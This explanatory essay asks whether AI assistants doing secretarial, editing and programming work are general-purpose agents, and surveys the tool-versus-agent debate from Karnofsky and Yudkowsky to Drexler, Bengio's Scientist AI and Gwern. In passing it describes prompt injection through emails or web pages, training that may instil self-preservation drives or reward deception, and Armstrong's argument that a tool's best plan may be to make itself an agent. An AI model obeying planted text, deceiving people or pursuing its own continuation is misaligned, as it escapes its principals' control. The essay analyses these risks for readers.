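# AI assistants as secretary, editor and programmer: are they general-purpose agents?

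## What the three jobs involve and what an AI agent is

An AI assistant is a program that takes a person's requests in ordinary language and helps carry them out. For most of the 2010s, assistants answered questions and ran single commands, such as setting a timer. The assistants of 2026 also send email, rearrange calendars, edit files, write and run code, and spend money. People have long given this kind of work to secretaries, editors and hired programmers. Writers on AI disagree about what such a system is. Some call it a tool or a bundle of separate services, while others call it an agent, perhaps even a general-purpose one. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns general-purpose agents.

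In a single request, a manager might ask an assistant to move Thursday's meeting, revise the attached report, and fix the script, a short program that draws the report's charts from a table of sales. These are tasks for a secretary, an editor and a programmer, respectively, and in each the writing is the smaller part of the work.

A secretary can write "could we do Friday instead?" in a few seconds, but first has to know who must attend, who can miss the meeting, which of the clashing appointments to move, and whether the manager would want eight colleagues to read the reason for the change. The secretary also speaks in the manager's name. People rearrange their Fridays once the invitation goes out, so changing the time again loses the manager some goodwill.

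An editor improves the report's sentences, but much of the skill is knowing what to leave alone, such as a clumsy phrase that the lawyers insisted on or a hedge that the author meant. An editor also checks the text against the charts, marks changes so that the author can reject them, and asks what the author meant when a sentence could be read two ways.

The outsourced programmer usually starts with the least information of the three, because someone outside the firm gets only a description of the fault. The programmer has to run the script, reproduce the fault, trace its cause, change the code, and check that nothing else relied on the old behaviour.

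The parts also depend on each other. Suppose the script has been counting December's sales twice. When the programmer fixes it, annual growth drops from the 13% in the report to about 4%, and the editor finds that a paragraph's whole argument depends on the wrong figure. The secretary might reasonably delay the meeting until the figures are right. A competent person doing all three jobs would notice all this without being asked, and would probably call the manager before changing the headline number.

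### The parts of an assistant

The products that accept such requests have two main parts, a model and a harness. The model is a large language model, a neural network that developers have trained on a great deal of text and that produces more text in reply to whatever it receives. It can't move a meeting on its own, so it needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and permissions and runs it in a loop. *Agents on the Desktop* (Andrew Ng, 2026) describes a method in which a developer writes functions for jobs like opening files, searching the web and sending messages, gives them to a strong model, sets the permissions, and lets the model choose which function to use when. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University, uses the word "scaffolding" for much the same software.

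The model and the harness interact through tool calls, which are structured requests from the model to run a function. For the meeting, the request might contain the name of a calendar function, the event's identifier and a new start time. The model only writes the request. The harness checks it against the permissions, runs the function and returns the result to the model as more text.

This arrangement doesn't have to produce an agent. A developer can fix the order of the steps in advance (fetch the email, summarise it, file the summary) and use the model only for the summarising. According to Ng, most practical systems other than coding agents worked that way until recently, because fixed sequences were more reliable. The alternative is to let the model choose each next step, which Ng considers important but still not entirely reliable.

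The word "agent" usually refers to a system that makes that choice, though Toner and colleagues found no consensus on a definition. A workable definition of an AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without step-by-step instructions. A general-purpose agent can do this across many unrelated kinds of task, including ones it wasn't specially built for.

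An assistant's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, in this case the manager. Its access is the accounts, files, money and communication channels it may use. Its autonomy is how far it acts without the principal's direction or approval, and its generality is the range of tasks it can do competently.

An assistant's access and autonomy are to a large extent settings, which a user can change without changing the model. By default, ChatGPT in OpenAI's desktop app can read and edit the files in one workspace and has to ask for anything further. Under "auto-review", an automatic check handles those requests in the user's place. Under "full access", ChatGPT can edit any file on the computer and run commands over the network without approval, which OpenAI warns significantly increases the risk of lost or leaked data. Access and autonomy can also vary separately. One assistant might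 be able to read an entire mailbox but need approval for every message it sends, while another might work all night without supervision on a single folder. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* treats permission to read from a connected account separately from permission to act in it.

### One run through the loop

The harness first gives the model a long text containing general instructions, a list of the tools and what each one does, any notes from earlier sessions, and the manager's request. The model replies with a tool call that asks for Thursday's calendar. The harness runs the call and adds the result, which shows two meetings, to the text. The model receives the whole text again, with the new lines at the end, and chooses its next step. It might search the manager's email for clues to which meeting the manager means, or stop and ask. Later in the same run, it executes the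 script, reads the suspicious total, opens the file, changes a line and executes the script again. The loop ends when the model replies with an ordinary message instead of a tool call, or when the harness stops it, for instance to get the manager's approval. If a service offers no function to call, the harness can send the model screenshots and carry out the clicks and keystrokes the model returns.

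In the usual design, the model doesn't change while it works. The text grows, and each choice depends on the request, the earlier actions and their results. An assistant can get from the script back to the report because the new growth figure of 4% and the old one of 13% are both in the text, and a good enough model will act on the mismatch. Mistakes also stay in the text, and later choices build on them.

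Long tasks are harder than short ones, even when no single step is hard, because, as Toner and colleagues point out, an agent may fail at each step. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is p to the power n. An agent with a 95% chance of success per step completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time; at 99%, it does so about 82% of the time. In May 2024, participants in their workshop asked one agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch.

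Agents have improved a great deal since then. The formula is also too pessimistic in one respect, because the loop lets an agent see an error and try again. How much that helps depends on the job. A script that crashes returns an error message, which the model can use at once. An invitation sent to the wrong Anna produces no such message, and neither does an edit that reverses the author's meaning.

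### From spell-checkers to personal agents

Software for offices and travellers long left the action to people. Spell-checkers, which appeared on large computers in the 1970s, marked a doubtful word, and the writer decided what to do about it. Route planners, which reached the web with MapQuest in 1996, drew a line on a map, and someone else drove. (Autocorrect, which replaces the word by itself, was already a small exception.)

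Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab described more ambitious agents in 1994, in *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. She and her colleagues had built programs that learned to sort email and schedule meetings by observing how a particular person did it. The program stored each situation along with what the person did. When a new message or invitation arrived, it found the most similar past cases, predicted the person's response and calculated a confidence level for the prediction. The user set two confidence thresholds. Above the higher one the program acted by itself, between the two it only made a suggestion, and below the lower one it did nothing. These thresholds were an autonomy setting, some thirty years before the ones in ChatGPT. The agents were not general-purpose, however, as the one that scheduled meetings could do nothing else.

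Voice assistants, beginning with Apple's Siri on the iPhone in 2011 and Amazon's Alexa in 2014, covered more kinds of request, but they mostly handled one command at a time, and each command triggered a function that developers had prepared. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could draft the manager's invitation, rewrite the report and propose a repair to the script, but the manager had to copy each result to where it belonged. In 2023 open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI wrapped language models in a harness, gave them a goal and let them run. According to Toner and colleagues, these agents got stuck far more often than they finished, but they were a sign that the step from generating text to taking actions might be smaller than people had assumed.

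A mass-market version followed on 17 July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a system that combined two earlier products: Operator, which could click and type on websites, and deep research, which gathered information and wrote it up. The system had its own virtual computer, with two kinds of browser and a terminal for running code. The uses OpenAI listed included rearranging meetings and updating spreadsheets while keeping their formatting, and they covered most of the manager's request. But the system was fairly weak at clerical work, scoring 45.5% on SpreadsheetBench, a test that uses real-world spreadsheets, against 71.3% for people. OpenAI trained it to ask before making a purchase and to refuse bank transfers, and required the user to watch while it sent email.

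OpenAI has already discontinued the product and now directs users to ChatGPT Work, whose cloud browser can continue a task after the user has closed the computer. OpenAI's *Getting started with ChatGPT* (2026) advises beginners to use Chat for a quick answer or a short draft, and Work for a larger task with an output they can review.

All of these systems waited for a request. Google presented this as a safety feature when it previewed automated errands for Android phones in *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026). An automation began with the user's command and stopped as soon as the task was over. The personal agents of autumn 2026 can also start tasks themselves. In *Profoundly Proactive* (2026), the investor and blogger M.G. Siegler considers this the main break with earlier assistants.

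Meta launched Muse, the first of the big companies' versions, on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. The article also reports that Muse runs on a separate virtual machine, which holds the user's data. At launch, Meta offered it only to adults in the United States.

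OpenAI followed with dots on 29 September. *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its announcement, describes an always-on agent that has its own cloud computer, connects to more than 4,000 apps and learns its user's preferences from feedback. Its range of work is close to that in the manager's request. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, debugging computer systems and writing software, and quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, comparing a dot to an engineer or a chief of staff. By 2 December, OpenAI was writing of assistants with "ongoing responsibilities" in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. In one of its examples, a dot notices a price cut on a television its user bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

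Google launched Gemini Spark for paying subscribers in May, and it became Tasks in October (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*). On 17 November Google made it free in six countries, as Woodward, a vice president at Google, announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026). Woodward had used it to book a car service appointment. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Gemini phoned two dealerships at once, said it was an AI, waited on hold, and had the appointment in Woodward's calendar in under five minutes.

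Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* comes closest to the manager's three-part request. It lists changing meeting times, editing specific sections of a document, and running code on a remote computer. Google also says that Gemini should ask for confirmation before it sends messages, modifies the user's data or buys anything, and that the user has to review its edits to shared documents.

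These accounts come mostly from the companies, which also picked the examples. They are good evidence of what the products can attempt, but rather poor evidence of how often they succeed. Google called Spark experimental and told users that their supervision was the most important protection. Even Siegler, who likes these products, thinks most people still have no idea what to do with them.

### Four questions inside one

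Whether an assistant is a general-purpose agent depends partly on whether it acts. Muse, dots and Gemini's tasks do, unlike a route planner or the ChatGPT of 2022.

Whether an assistant is a general-purpose agent also depends on how widely it can act. Maes's scheduling program did one office chore. A product that can phone a garage, rewrite a page and run a program is much more plausibly general-purpose. However, its features could be many narrow functions behind a single text box, and it may do some of these tasks much better than others.

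An assistant doesn't have to work unsupervised to be an agent. Under the definition above, it has to choose its own steps, but it can still wait for the manager's approval before each one takes effect. An assistant on the strictest permission setting can therefore be a general-purpose agent, though a closely supervised one, as a new secretary might be. Toner and colleagues, who treat agency as a matter of degree, rate a simple personal assistant as "moderately agentic".

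None of this determines whose goals the actions serve. In the simplest case, the assistant pursues the goals its principal stated. But a dot that goes after a refund for the television is pursuing a goal that it inferred and its user never mentioned. An assistant can also be misled by prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in an email or a web page that the assistant mistakes for an instruction from its principal. Both OpenAI and Google warn their users about this. Some researchers also worry that training could leave a system with aims that no principal chose. A system could act widely and independently in any of these cases, so the manager who learns that the new assistant is a general-purpose agent still doesn't know whose goals it will serve.

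## The view that an assistant is a tool or a service

Some writers hold that a system can be highly capable, and useful in many kinds of work, without pursuing goals of its own. On this view, the manager's assistant is more like a route planner than a new member of staff. The view is older than today's assistants, and its supporters have revised it a good deal as AI has changed.

### Karnofsky's tool

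In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to make advanced AI safe. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the part in which he accused the institute of neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool AI is an AI system that computes and displays an answer and leaves every action to a person. (LessWrong, the forum that hosted the debate, credits Karnofsky with the term.)

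His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and try again. Nothing in the program depends on the driver accepting the route, so deceiving the driver would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky generalised this into two sets of instructions. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool displays A with its likely effects and the other options that scored well. The tool's instructions don't include making P large in the world, so Karnofsky thought it "a category error" to describe such a program as wanting something. It might misread a question and rank the wrong route first, but that would be an ordinary mistake. He distinguished this kind of tool from an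 "oracle", which the institute usually pictured as an agent with goals of its own, confined and answering questions.

Karnofsky also thought people should expect AI systems to be tools. Nearly all software already worked this way or could easily do so. Even Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show Jeopardy!, could list its best answers with their scores. If programmers can separate scoring actions from executing them, they can leave out the execution, however advanced the scoring becomes. People could then inspect the system's plans and experiment with it before letting it act on anything. Karnofsky suspected that all intelligence divides in this way, though he wasn't highly confident.

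One objection was that a tool needs data, and collecting data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that the tool would treat its data as fixed, perhaps with a small set of safe lookups, and would propose any further collection to its users. Users could stop reviewing particular steps once experience showed that those steps worked as intended. Others told him that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, an argument that the writer Gwern Branwen later developed. Karnofsky replied that this called for security against reckless builders, who were unlikely to apply the institute's theories.

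Today's assistants keep more of Karnofsky's separation between working out an action and carrying it out than one might expect. If a harness showed the manager every tool call and ran none of them, the assistant would be close to a tool in Karnofsky's sense. But relying on a fixed data set, which he calls D, suits some jobs better than others. A route planner can work from a stored map, whereas an assistant working as a programmer has to run the faulty script, which involves more than looking up data.

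### Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky sketched the tool as a short program that builds a scoring function from the user's request, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, thought the proposal sounded safe mainly because Karnofsky had put it in plain English. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) listed four parts that the sketch named but did not explain: working out what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding a good plan without trying every plan, and explaining the result. He argued that an agent would need nearly the same parts, so making a tool safe would take much the same expertise.

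Finding the plan is hard even when a program can predict consequences perfectly. It is easy to calculate what a sequence of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, but by Yudkowsky's account it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. On a problem as open as "figure out how to do X", a program will return a good plan but not the best one, and which plan it returns will depend on how it searches as well as on what the user asked for.

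People may also be unable to check the plan. A planning system might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm by inspection that the protein would fold as predicted. If the designers therefore require plans that people can understand, the program has to choose its explanations by predicting their effect on the reader, so it is now optimising something about a person. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool only displays a sentence saying that death is certain and close. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

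A milder version of the problem, closer to office work, came up in the comments, where Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A useful display has to mention the music, but it can't list every effect of every plan, so the program needs some way to identify the effects people care about. Similarly, if a manager is asked to approve moving Thursday's meeting to Friday, and the summary leaves out that the only person who can explain the sales figures is away that day, requiring the manager's approval won't prevent the mistake.

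He also disputed the claim that software naturally makes suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car applies stability control, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Users mostly notice the small part of software that interacts with them.

Karnofsky replied that developers had solved such problems before. Google Maps works from limited inputs, and most drivers couldn't follow its calculations, but its display lets them understand and correct the route. He thought it safer, and probably faster, to build such a system and examine its output than to prove it safe in advance. Yudkowsky answered that route planning was far too simple a comparison. The program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could easily explain why it recommended a film.

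Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were both partly right. Developers arrived at today's assistants by building and testing, as Karnofsky preferred, and understanding ordinary requests has been much less of an obstacle than Yudkowsky feared. But Karnofsky's case for safety relied on people being able to see the calculation behind a choice. A language model doesn't work through a list of scored actions, and its stated reasons for a choice may not be the real ones. People can see the action an assistant proposes, which is useful but much less than he had in mind.

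### Drexler's services

Karnofsky had described a single program. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that general intelligence could instead consist of a large and growing pool of AI services, none of which had to be general itself. An AI service is an AI system, or several combined, that performs a bounded task on request. If a client needed something that no service could do, development services in the pool would design, test and release a system that could.

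The report's main example is translation. A superb translator of written text might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task would still end once it had turned one text into another. Training the system for quality and efficiency would concentrate its computation on the text and penalise computation spent on anything else. Drexler also distinguishes learning from competence. A child seems intelligent because it can learn, while an expert seems intelligent because of existing skill, and the two are hard to separate in people. With AI, developers can train a system, freeze it and release a stable version, which makes it much easier to test.

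Many accounts of dangerous AI assume that a sufficiently intelligent system will maximise something, often relying on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a decision-maker's preferences are consistent in certain ways, there is a function u that gives each outcome o a number, and the decision-maker always chooses the action a with the highest expected value, the sum over outcomes of P(o | a) × u(o). Drexler points out that these conditions are easy to satisfy. A program that never acts satisfies them, as does one that acts only once and so has no opportunity to be inconsistent. A translator's u can depend only on the current translation. A group of services, each with its own u, need not maximise any common function.

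Gathering resources and avoiding being switched off would help with almost any long-term goal, so these accounts treat them as likely behaviour. But a service that has to deliver a limited result by a certain time, with limited resources, would be wasting effort on them.

Drexler also answers the patient's case. An adviser that chooses messages by the effects of showing them has an incentive to manipulate the reader. An adviser can instead rank actions by what would happen if the client took them, then report the ranking with costs and risks. The medical tool would have compared treatments without scoring the patient's reaction to its wording. This removes the incentive that troubled Yudkowsky, but deciding which effects to report remains difficult. Drexler also warned that competition might still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

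He wrote in the report, "People will want AI systems that plan and act in the world," and he expected development services to supply stable agents for particular tasks. But he denied that anyone needed a self-improving general agent to get general ability, or would gain much by building one. He also thought services carried serious risks, since they could help malicious people or make a dangerous agent easier to build.

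### The three jobs as services

Of the manager's three tasks, editing is the most like translation. The assistant receives a text and instructions and returns a marked-up text, and the author accepts or rejects each change. Checking the report against its charts may take knowledge of statistics and of the company, but the task is still limited to the document and the request.

The programmer has to act, but can work on a copy of the script and the sales table. A description of the fault, a set of tests and a limit on computing time define the scope of the job, which ends with a proposed change that the client can review. A programming service can therefore run code hundreds of times without affecting anything the company relies on.

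A secretary's work is harder to treat as a service with clear limits. Moving one meeting is a service that takes calendars and a request and produces an invitation. But the job as a whole has no natural end, and today's choices depend on what happened last month. A developer who followed Drexler would probably divide the job into short, separate tasks, such as proposing a time or drafting a reply, and have the manager approve anything that leaves the office.

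This account explains the individual jobs more easily than the connections between them. The repair service finishes when the script counts December once, and the editing service finishes when the sentences are better. Neither task includes noticing that growth is now 4% while the report still gives 13%. Another service has to compare the results, work out what they mean for the manager's request and choose what to do next. Drexler's model allows for this, because high-level services coordinate narrower ones. However, a coordinator that chooses its own steps across scheduling, editing and programming also fits the definition of a general-purpose agent fairly well. Calling it a service is still informative, since it implies that its goals end with the request, but doesn't settle whether it is an agent.

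### What survives of the services account

Drexler returned to his report in 2023, a few months after the release of GPT-4. He thought its picture of AI development fitted events quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one model could translate, summarise, write code and serve as a personal assistant.

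He saw some support for his view in this, because general ability makes specialisation easier. Developers can fit one model to a narrow role with extra training or a suitable prompt. But he conceded that it considerably weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. General agents now looked easier to build, and he thought people would probably build them. He was also concerned that language models, which he regarded as having no goals, could play the part of an agent with harmful ones. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent would be more valuable than an equally capable set of task-focused systems.

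As a forecast of how engineers would produce general ability, the 2019 account did rather poorly. The same model can now sit behind all three of the manager's tasks, and the tools and instructions around it do most of the specialising. The doubt about demand looks weaker too, with Meta, OpenAI and Google all offering personal agents. (Drexler's main target was the self-transforming agent with open-ended goals, and none of these products is that.)

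His argument about goals has held up much better. A general model can carry out one request and then stop, so broad competence evidently doesn't require a broad or permanent goal. But the source of the limits has changed. A translation program of 2019 stayed within its task partly because it couldn't do anything else, while an assistant of 2026 does so largely because of its instructions, training and permissions, and the user can relax the permissions from a menu. OpenAI's dots, which have "ongoing responsibilities", already work without a time limit.

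### Scientist AI

Karnofsky assumed that software would have no wants unless somebody put them there. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio fears that current training methods put them there by accident, in which case researchers would have to build a pure tool deliberately. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) object to two methods. A model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what its outputs achieve, can favour deception when it earns the reward.

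Their alternative is "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without trying to bring anything about. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. They want it to help human scientists, check actions that AI agents propose, and assist research on safer advanced AI. In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*.

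Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Scientist AI would be easy to convert into an agent. Someone could ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, tell it what happened and ask again. An assistant's harness runs essentially the same loop. They therefore call for technical guardrails, security around the system, and laws against misuse.

LawZero's researchers have since worked out much of the design. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree and proposes to raise a system's intelligence while limiting its goal-directedness and its means of acting. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) followed in July with a formal argument setting out conditions under which training would be unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

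Their method begins with the data. If a newspaper prints a claim, the data set records that this newspaper printed it on a certain date, and leaves the truth of the claim as a separate unknown. A threat or a lie then becomes evidence about its author, where an ordinary language model would learn to continue it. From these records the researchers would train a Predictor. Given a context x and a statement y, it returns Q(y | x), which approximates the probability that a Bayesian reasoner would give y in that context after seeing all the data. (A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in.)

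Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards a Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Training a chatbot on users' approval breaks this rule, because it rewards answers for their effect on people. Finally, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much an answer or action would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. The system withholds the answer or action if the increase is above a set threshold.

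The central result of the 2026 paper is an upper limit on the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause too much harm even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To define R, the researchers group all possible Predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. For example, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. The paper gives no measured values, but it argues that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards that coordination.

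The case for a small R is fairly convincing if one imagines Predictors drawn at random. The case for a small C is harder to judge without a trained system, because a network's errors can share a cause and so be correlated even when nothing rewards the correlation. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical post on LessWrong, argues that the method is likely to fall short for both practical and theoretical reasons. The researchers acknowledge that their result doesn't cover honest mistakes from too little data, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor. They have also listed requirements for the step that turns raw text into records of who claimed what, but they don't yet have a finished algorithm for it.

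An assistant along these lines would still act. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agentic part of the system proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts what the patch would do. For the manager, the agentic part might draft the invitation while the Predictor estimated the chance that it would reveal a confidential reason to eight colleagues. The tool in this design is the Predictor, which checks the agent's work. It would have to do this while the assistant reads email from strangers, and Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover prompt injection.

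## The view that useful assistants become agents

Karnofsky expected AI systems to be tools because programmers could always leave out the step that executes a plan. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that people will put that step back in for two reasons. First, a system that acts is worth more than one that waits for a person to approve and carry out each action. Second, a system that chooses its own data, experiments and computations becomes more capable than one that doesn't.

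### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay in each decision. Improving the program can never make the firm trade more than twice as fast as it does now.

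The person can also add mistakes. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players picked from moves the program suggested. According to Gwern, from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of the person's errors, some as trivial as a misclick.

This favours agents only if the person's part takes up much of the time or cost, the system does nearly as well without the person, and buyers are free to choose such a system. Gwern allows for some of these conditions, concluding that people will prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse" and granting that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to them.

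Programming fits these premises best. Suppose that repairing the manager's script takes 40 tool calls of five seconds each, and the manager needs 20 seconds to approve each one. The assistant works for 200 seconds and the manager for 800, so h is 80%, and even an infinitely fast model would make the job only 1.25 times as fast. If the assistant instead works on a copy, and the manager spends three minutes reviewing the finished change, the job takes 380 seconds rather than 1,000. Most of the gain comes from dropping the intermediate approvals, and the manager still approves the final change.

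The argument that useful assistants become agents is weaker for the secretary's job. Moving a meeting takes a few calls, and only the invitation affects anyone else. Colleagues may take hours to answer it, so a twenty-second wait for the manager's approval hardly matters unless the manager can't be reached. The argument is weaker still for editing, because an author who cares about the report has to read the changes anyway.

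Companies built programming agents early. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted that between February and June of that year Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each released an agent that edits files and runs commands. Agents for office errands took longer. OpenAI's Altman had suggested that the first agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, and a colleague gave paperwork and hotel bookings as examples. A year later, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport explained why this hadn't happened. Gwern's "unless" allows for roughly this kind of delay.

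Some programming work is now too large for a person to approve each step. Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026) describe in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* how their company's agent spent two weeks directing more than 2,000 other agents to rewrite its own software in a different programming language. The agents used over 200 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and sent one another more than 16,000 messages. They could also check the new version against the old one, whereas most office work has no existing version to check against.

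Amdahl's law limits agents too. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, points out that a model can write far more code than a person without making anyone 100 times as productive. The model's weaker judgement and its difficulty in checking its own work become the bottleneck, so people who no longer write the code can end up with more of it to check.

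### Learning by acting

Gwern's second argument begins with what Gwern calls a trivial proof. An agent can always restrict itself to giving answers, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help. The proof doesn't show how much better the agent would be, so Gwern lists many choices that improve learning. A network can choose which parts of an input get more computation, and when to stop computing. A training program can choose the next example, which helps because a classifier that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat will learn very little from another dog. On one toy problem, a learner that picks its own examples needs on the order of log(1/ε) of them to reach an error rate of ε, while a passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten examples instead of a thousand.

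A system can learn some things only by acting. Random robot-arm movements would probably include no successful grips, so a program that studied them would never learn what a successful grip looks like. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that the human games never reached.

The argument holds only if the system's choices affect what it learns, its results can be scored reliably, and its mistakes do little harm during practice. Programming again meets these conditions well, because the system can break a copy of a script without damaging the original, and tests can score the repair. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks in close imitations of real sessions with the company's coding tool. The model explores the files,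 runs commands and edits the code, and its reward depends on whether the code is correct, concise and well made.

Developers can simulate parts of a secretary's work. Shuai Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-CUA*, trained a model to operate a computer by screen, mouse and keyboard, using mock web services and about 40,000 tasks whose outcomes a program could check. In some tasks, a simulated user supplied a missing fact only if the model asked. A program can check that a meeting has been moved to Friday, but it can't easily check whether the manager minds eight colleagues knowing why it was moved.

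Editing is the hardest of the three to score. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) observes that coding has usually had the largest share of reinforcement learning, and that no simple test can grade most professional documents because their quality depends on judgement and taste. The company designed a separate reward for each task and reports an average gain of 4.1 points on six tests of office work. This suggests that such training can improve a model's documents, though the model will learn bad habits if its writing is poorly judged.

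So far, people and their software have made most of the choices that Gwern wanted the learner to make. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted Schulman, described a supply chain of companies building practice environments for skills like using a browser or Excel. Patel thought a model able to learn on the job would make this pointless. Bai and colleagues go some way towards Gwern's picture by using their model's own results to select its lessons. The model attempts each candidate task eight times, and they keep the tasks it solves at least once but not every time. Cursor goes a little further by having earlier versions of its model set up practice environments for later ones.

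Even if the learning argument is entirely right, it applies to training, and a developer can decide separately how the finished product works. A model might train as an agent, acting a million times in a simulated office, and then be sold as a tool, in a harness that displays its tool calls without executing them. Bai and colleagues' browser extension asks the user to confirm consequential steps, and only the economic argument gives a reason to remove those confirmations.

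### Armstrong's argument about the best plan

The researcher Stuart Armstrong reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, those resources include the tool itself, which is clever and perhaps able to improve itself. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". This step needn't be explicit in the plan. It could happen as a by-product, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

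One commenter objected that a tool does nothing by default, and that a tool told to do a limited task "and stop" would not create an agent that carries on. Someone replied that stopping after suggesting a plan does not limit what the plan contains. A participant in the same discussion acknowledged that the argument clearly works in a toy case, and that the real question was how far it extends beyond one.

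In an office, the argument applies widely, and the results are mostly harmless. If a manager asks how to spend less time rescheduling meetings, "connect me to your calendar and let me do it" is probably good advice. But Armstrong also wrote that the tool would be "motivated" to bring this about, and that doesn't follow. A program can rank a plan first without caring whether anyone adopts it, just as a route planner can recommend the motorway. The danger is greater if the manager can't foresee the effects of a complicated plan, which was Yudkowsky's original objection to tools.

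### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build agents and find them useful, but in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, and in comments below it, he disputes where the agents' intelligence comes from. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, and the strength belongs to the person and the forklift together. Barak thinks a language model trained to predict text is a forklift for intelligence, with no goals of its own, that a person or an AI agent can use to pursue theirs.

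Barak's main reason is that nobody could run trillions of training steps if the model had to act and wait for a reward at each one. In 2023 he estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind a system like GPT-3.5 went into predicting static data, with a light "adapter" on top to make it a chatbot or an agent. One commenter replied that training a network to accomplish many difficult tasks is training it to be an agent, whatever it learned beforehand.

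Developers have since done much more of such training. In June 2025, Dylan Patel and Kourabi wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that laboratories still spent little on it compared with pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text. But SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* later attributed 18 months of progress in OpenAI's models, all built on the same base model, to reinforcement learning and other work done after pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that training after pretraining used more computation than the pretraining of the base model. Pretraining therefore accounted for less than half of that system's training computation, compared with Barak's figure of 99.9%.

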